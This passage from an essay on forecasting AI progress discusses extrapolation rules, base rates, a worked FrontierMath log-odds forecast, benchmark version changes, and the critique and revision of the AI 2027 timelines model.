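The institute cautions that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which then didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark scores change quickly. On the four AI Digest benchmarks scored in percentages, a person who assumed no change during 2025 would have missed by 40 points on average (30 if they started from o3's scores), while the respondents' median forecasts missed by 10. But the no-change rule would have beaten the respondents on public concern about technology, which rose much less than they expected.

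There is a stronger case for using trend rules to forecast AI. Grace and colleagues (2017) cite a long-term study in which political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation. They add that long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been strikingly regular, even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable. A trend rule should therefore work better for a benchmark with several years of scores than for a single famous problem.

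### Writing the trend down

In a written trend rule, the forecaster states which data they are using, over what period and on what scale. The rule is meant to counter adjusting too little from today's number, underestimating exponential growth, and misreading very low or very high percentages. Someone who has written "the horizon doubles every four months" can't drift to a lower number without noticing, even if the correct one looks absurd.

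Many people who believe they are extrapolating have no rule for doing so. Epoch AI read 33 explanations of the AI Digest revenue forecasts and found 22 vague, including some that claimed to extrapolate previous trends without saying which ones.

The same survey offers modest evidence that extrapolation helps. On RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks, respondents who relied more on past rates of improvement tended to forecast scores between 0.9 and 1.2, and the actual score was 1.13. Those who forecast more than 1.2 tended to stress reasons for rapid progress, such as companies training their models for such tasks. Those who forecast less than 0.9 gave hardly any reasons. However, few respondents explained their forecasts, and those who extrapolated reached different numbers, often without naming their data.

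### Base rates, parts and wording

To use a base rate, a forecaster picks a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, and checks how often or how fast the event happened in it. This targets the error people made in the Tom W. experiment. The training that improved accuracy in geopolitical tournaments taught this method alongside others, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from using base rates.

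The hard part is choosing the reference class, since some superforecasters were misled by using earlier waves of AI hype as theirs. A narrow, numerical class, such as how much comparable benchmarks improved in a year, helps forecasters rely less on their general impression of AI.

Splitting a milestone into parts targets the tendency to underestimate the chance that at least one of several routes will succeed. OpenAI's weapons rating, for example, could rise if AI helped either experts or beginners enough. A person who gave the expert route a 10% chance and the beginner route 25% should, if the two were independent, have put the total at

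1 − 0.90 × 0.75 ≈ 33%

Splitting a forecast into parts can't correct a poor estimate of one part. Epoch AI found that AI Digest respondents hadn't expected AI to give beginners meaningful help.

Splitting a milestone into parts is riskier for HLMI, where AI must meet every requirement. Ten requirements with a 90% chance each have a combined chance of 35% if they are independent, but close to 90% if they all depend on the same underlying progress. A forecaster who simply multiplies the chances may therefore predict a date that is much too late. The case for splitting is mainly arithmetical, and the forecaster still has to judge how closely the parts are related.

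Asking forecasters for both a year and a probability is meant to counter the effect of question wording. A person might name 2045 as the year when HLMI reaches a 50% chance, then give it a 30% chance by 2045 when asked for a probability. Seeing both answers together forces them to change one. This check is worth making because the framing alone moved the date by 17 years in the ESPAI experiments. But each respondent saw only one framing, so the experiments don't show that the reconciled date would be more accurate.

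Of these procedures, taking the median across forecasters has the best evidence behind it and probably takes the least effort, but it reduces noise and doesn't correct a bias that the forecasters share.

### Deciding in advance what a result will mean

Forecasters can also write down, before a result comes in, how far it will move them. This targets both overreaction and underreaction. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, and thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will pass 80% on a certain benchmark this year. They plan to move to 45% if it does and to 20% if it doesn't. The plan is consistent, because

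0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 20% = 30%

If they had planned to move to 60% after a high score, the average would have been 36%, and they would have needed either to raise today's forecast or to plan a smaller jump. Once the result is known, the note also limits how much excitement can raise the forecast, and makes it harder to decide that the test was easy all along.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends something similar to governments. It suggests that planners revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines if, for example, AI completes several-week software projects on its own or automates more than half of AI research. This is advice, not evidence that the procedure works, and it doesn't specify how large the revision should be. Participants in the 2023 exchange on AI risk did estimate how much particular discoveries would change their forecasts, so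 researchers should be able to check by 2030 whether the forecasts changed that much.

### A FrontierMath forecast, worked through

The best FrontierMath score was 2% before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, 24% with o3, and 40.7% at the end of 2025. A forecaster at the end of 2025 could predict the best score a year later with a simple rule that assumes the score will rise as much in 2026 as it did in 2025, measured in log-odds (the scale that stretches out scores near 0% and 100%).

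If the year starts from 2%, the rise was

ln(0.407 ÷ 0.593) − ln(0.02 ÷ 0.98) ≈ −0.38 + 3.89 ≈ 3.52

Adding the year's rise of 3.52 in log-odds to −0.38 gives 3.14, or a score of 96%. If the year starts from 24%, the rise was only 0.78, and the same rule gives 60%.

Moving the start of the year by a few weeks therefore changes the forecast by 36 percentage points. Starting from 2% treats o3's jump as part of a normal year's progress, so the forecast includes another jump. Starting from 24% treats it as a one-off. The rule doesn't specify which starting point to use, so the forecaster still has to decide what a striking recent result means, even though the rule was supposed to constrain that judgement.

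A base rate can help with that choice. Scores on Cybench and OSWorld, whose starting values o3 didn't change, both rose by about 2.1 in log-odds over the same year. An increase of that size would take FrontierMath to 85%. Two benchmarks are a small reference class, and OSWorld's maintainers altered many of its tasks mid-year, but neither increase depends on how impressive o3 seemed.

According to Todd, AI had scored 94% by September 2026. But these scores don't all measure the same thing, so we can't conclude from the 94% that starting from 2% was right.

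The 24% figure is the shakiest. Someone from Epoch AI commented under the forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* that OpenAI had announced two scores for o3, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. Epoch AI didn't know what the higher one meant. OpenAI might have used far more computing power, given the model extra tools, or taken the most common answer from many attempts. Epoch AI's own tests of o3 later produced a best score of 18.7%. Each of these numbers is a defensible starting point:

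| Starting score | Source | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Best model before o3 | 96% |
| 10% | Upper limit of OpenAI's lower score for o3 | 81% |
| 18.7% | Epoch AI's best score for o3 | 67% |
| 24% | Score shown to AI Digest respondents after o3 | 60% |

The problems also changed. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) uses Epoch AI's results on a private set of 290 problems dated February 28, 2025, more than two months after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the solutions to 237 of those problems. This could have inflated its models' scores, but the evidence that it did is weak. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant.

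The largest change came in 2026. On May 11, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The finished audit corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a Backlist digest of Epoch AI's posts. Scores rose as a result.

If a third of the problems had wrong answers or no answer, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67% on the old version. The highest score before the correction was GPT-5.4 Pro's 50%. The 94% must therefore come from the corrected version, and a forecaster who predicted 96% would probably have been wrong about the uncorrected one.

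We can roughly adjust for this. Suppose that a third of the old problems were flawed and that every model failed all of them. A score of 40.7% then means that AI solved 61% of the sound problems. Likewise, 24% becomes 36%, and 2% becomes 3%. Repeating the calculation with the adjusted scores gives 99% from the low starting point and 81% from the high one. On these assumptions, the correction accounts for more than half of the 34-point miss that came from starting at 24%. (The true adjustment would differ, because a model can sometimes match a wrong answer key, and because the audit eventually found more errors.)

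The correction also affects how other forecasts should be judged. LEAP's median expert predicted a score of 75% by 2030, which was probably higher than a perfect model could have scored on the uncorrected problems. The solution of a Millennium problem shows that AI's progress in mathematics still surprised the experts, but the gap between 75% and 94% is not a reliable measure of how much.

### Where trend rules break down

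METR's time horizons have changed version as well. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven AI systems that METR had measured with both the original version and its successor. Each doubling on the old scale corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A trend with a doubling time of seven months on the old scale would therefore have one of

7 ÷ 1.206 ≈ 5.8 months

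on the new scale, without any AI having improved. With so few systems the estimate is rough, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.0 to 6.9 months. The new version may well be the more accurate of the two. The danger lies in putting old measurements of early models beside new measurements of recent ones, which can create an acceleration or hide one. A forecaster can avoid this by recalculating the whole trend on one version, and Epoch AI has helped by publishing corrected FrontierMath scores for some older models.

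Costa tried to forecast AI milestones from public records and concluded that the records could not support a forecast without strong assumptions. Only seven of the 62 systems in his sample had both a published estimate of the computing power used in training and a METR time horizon, so he couldn't reliably relate one to the other. He also found that 52 of the 71 main measurements came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa chose the sample himself, and it isn't a census of AI research, but his findings suggest that forecasts that seem to confirm one another may depend on the same data. If three groups extend the same METR data and all arrive at 2029, an error in that data would affect all three forecasts.

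A benchmark can also become useless for forecasting when models score close to its maximum. The FrontierMath rule that starts from 2% would predict 99.9% for the end of 2027 if applied for another year. Even if accurate, that prediction would not help forecast progress on harder mathematics. Ho and colleagues built their common scale to address this problem, using overlapping results to connect 38 benchmarks of different difficulty. Leading models improved by 0.55 units a year on that scale, which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Three more years at that rate would bring them to about 4.4 units by October 2028.

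They call this forecast naive because it ignores whatever is driving the trend. If investment dries up or a new training method appears, the trend will change in a way the rule can't predict. They also found that progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, so the past rate depends on which years a forecaster includes. Using the scale also means assuming that a single number can describe a model's ability. In their data, Claude models did better at coding than their overall scores predicted, and worse on a test that involves images.

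### How intuition gets back into a model

HLMI and similar milestones have no score to extrapolate, so a forecaster needs a model that connects them to something measurable. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published such a model alongside *AI 2027* to forecast when the leading company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two methods extrapolated METR's time horizons until they reached a level the forecasters judged sufficient for a superhuman coder.

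That June titotal, the blogger who later analysed LEAP's question about scenarios, published a long critique of the model. One target was its assumption about growth. The forecasters had put 45% of their weight on "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon is 10% easier than the one before. If progress is otherwise steady and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, the one after that 3.65, and so on. Even an endless series of such doublings takes only

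4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. The starting horizon doesn't appear in this formula. As titotal pointed out, an AI that could manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds would reach infinity on the same day as one that could manage 15 minutes.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from December 2025, defends the general idea of faster-than-exponential growth. An AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, so if anyone ever builds one, time horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The response's answer about the nanoseconds is that doubling gets easier as AI becomes more capable, so a model that starts from a much weaker AI should also start with a much longer doubling time.

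This answers the objection about nanoseconds well, but it doesn't explain why each doubling should be 10% easier. Eli Lifland later estimated the figure from his own experience of how coding projects change as they get longer. He got about 7% by comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks, and about 30% by comparing weeks with years. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon would become infinite after about 64 months at 7%, or 15 months at 30%. He didn't consider the estimates strong evidence, but thought them substantial relative to the other evidence available. With these estimates, the model's output depends heavily on one person's intuition, even though it comes from a formula.

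titotal drew several curves that fit METR's measurements about equally well but implied very different futures, so the existing data can't show which curve is right. The AI Futures Project agrees, and says it would happily have published that part of the critique itself. titotal also objected that the simulation never used the second method's curve, which was fitted to RE-Bench scores. Instead, the forecasters entered their own estimates of when AI would reach the required score.

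Another problem appeared when titotal ran the model backwards. A model of how AI progress speeds up should also give sensible values for past years, but this one didn't, largely because of a bug in the code. Fixing the bug made the forecast date about nine months later. After the forecasters dealt with all the problems found by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and made a few small improvements of their own, the median date from the simpler method (with Lifland's settings) moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters admit that they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing it.

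titotal argues that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with neither a strong theoretical justification nor a good fit to past data, and should prefer plans that would work under very different timelines. The AI Futures Project replies that "the alternative to modeling is vibes", and that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. Someone deciding whether to spend years at law school has to assume something about AI, even if they don't put a number on it.

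The corrections partly support each position. Two outsiders could find the errors only because the forecasters had published their code and offered to pay for criticism. They could not have checked an intuitive forecast in the same way. But a reader who saw only "August 2027" could not have known that mistakes and debatable choices had shifted the date by more than two years. Publishing the date under several plausible assumptions, as in the table of FrontierMath starting points, would have made this visible. The group's forecasts have since returned to 2027 because of newer evidence, so the arrival of a superhuman coder that year would not show that the original calculation was sound.
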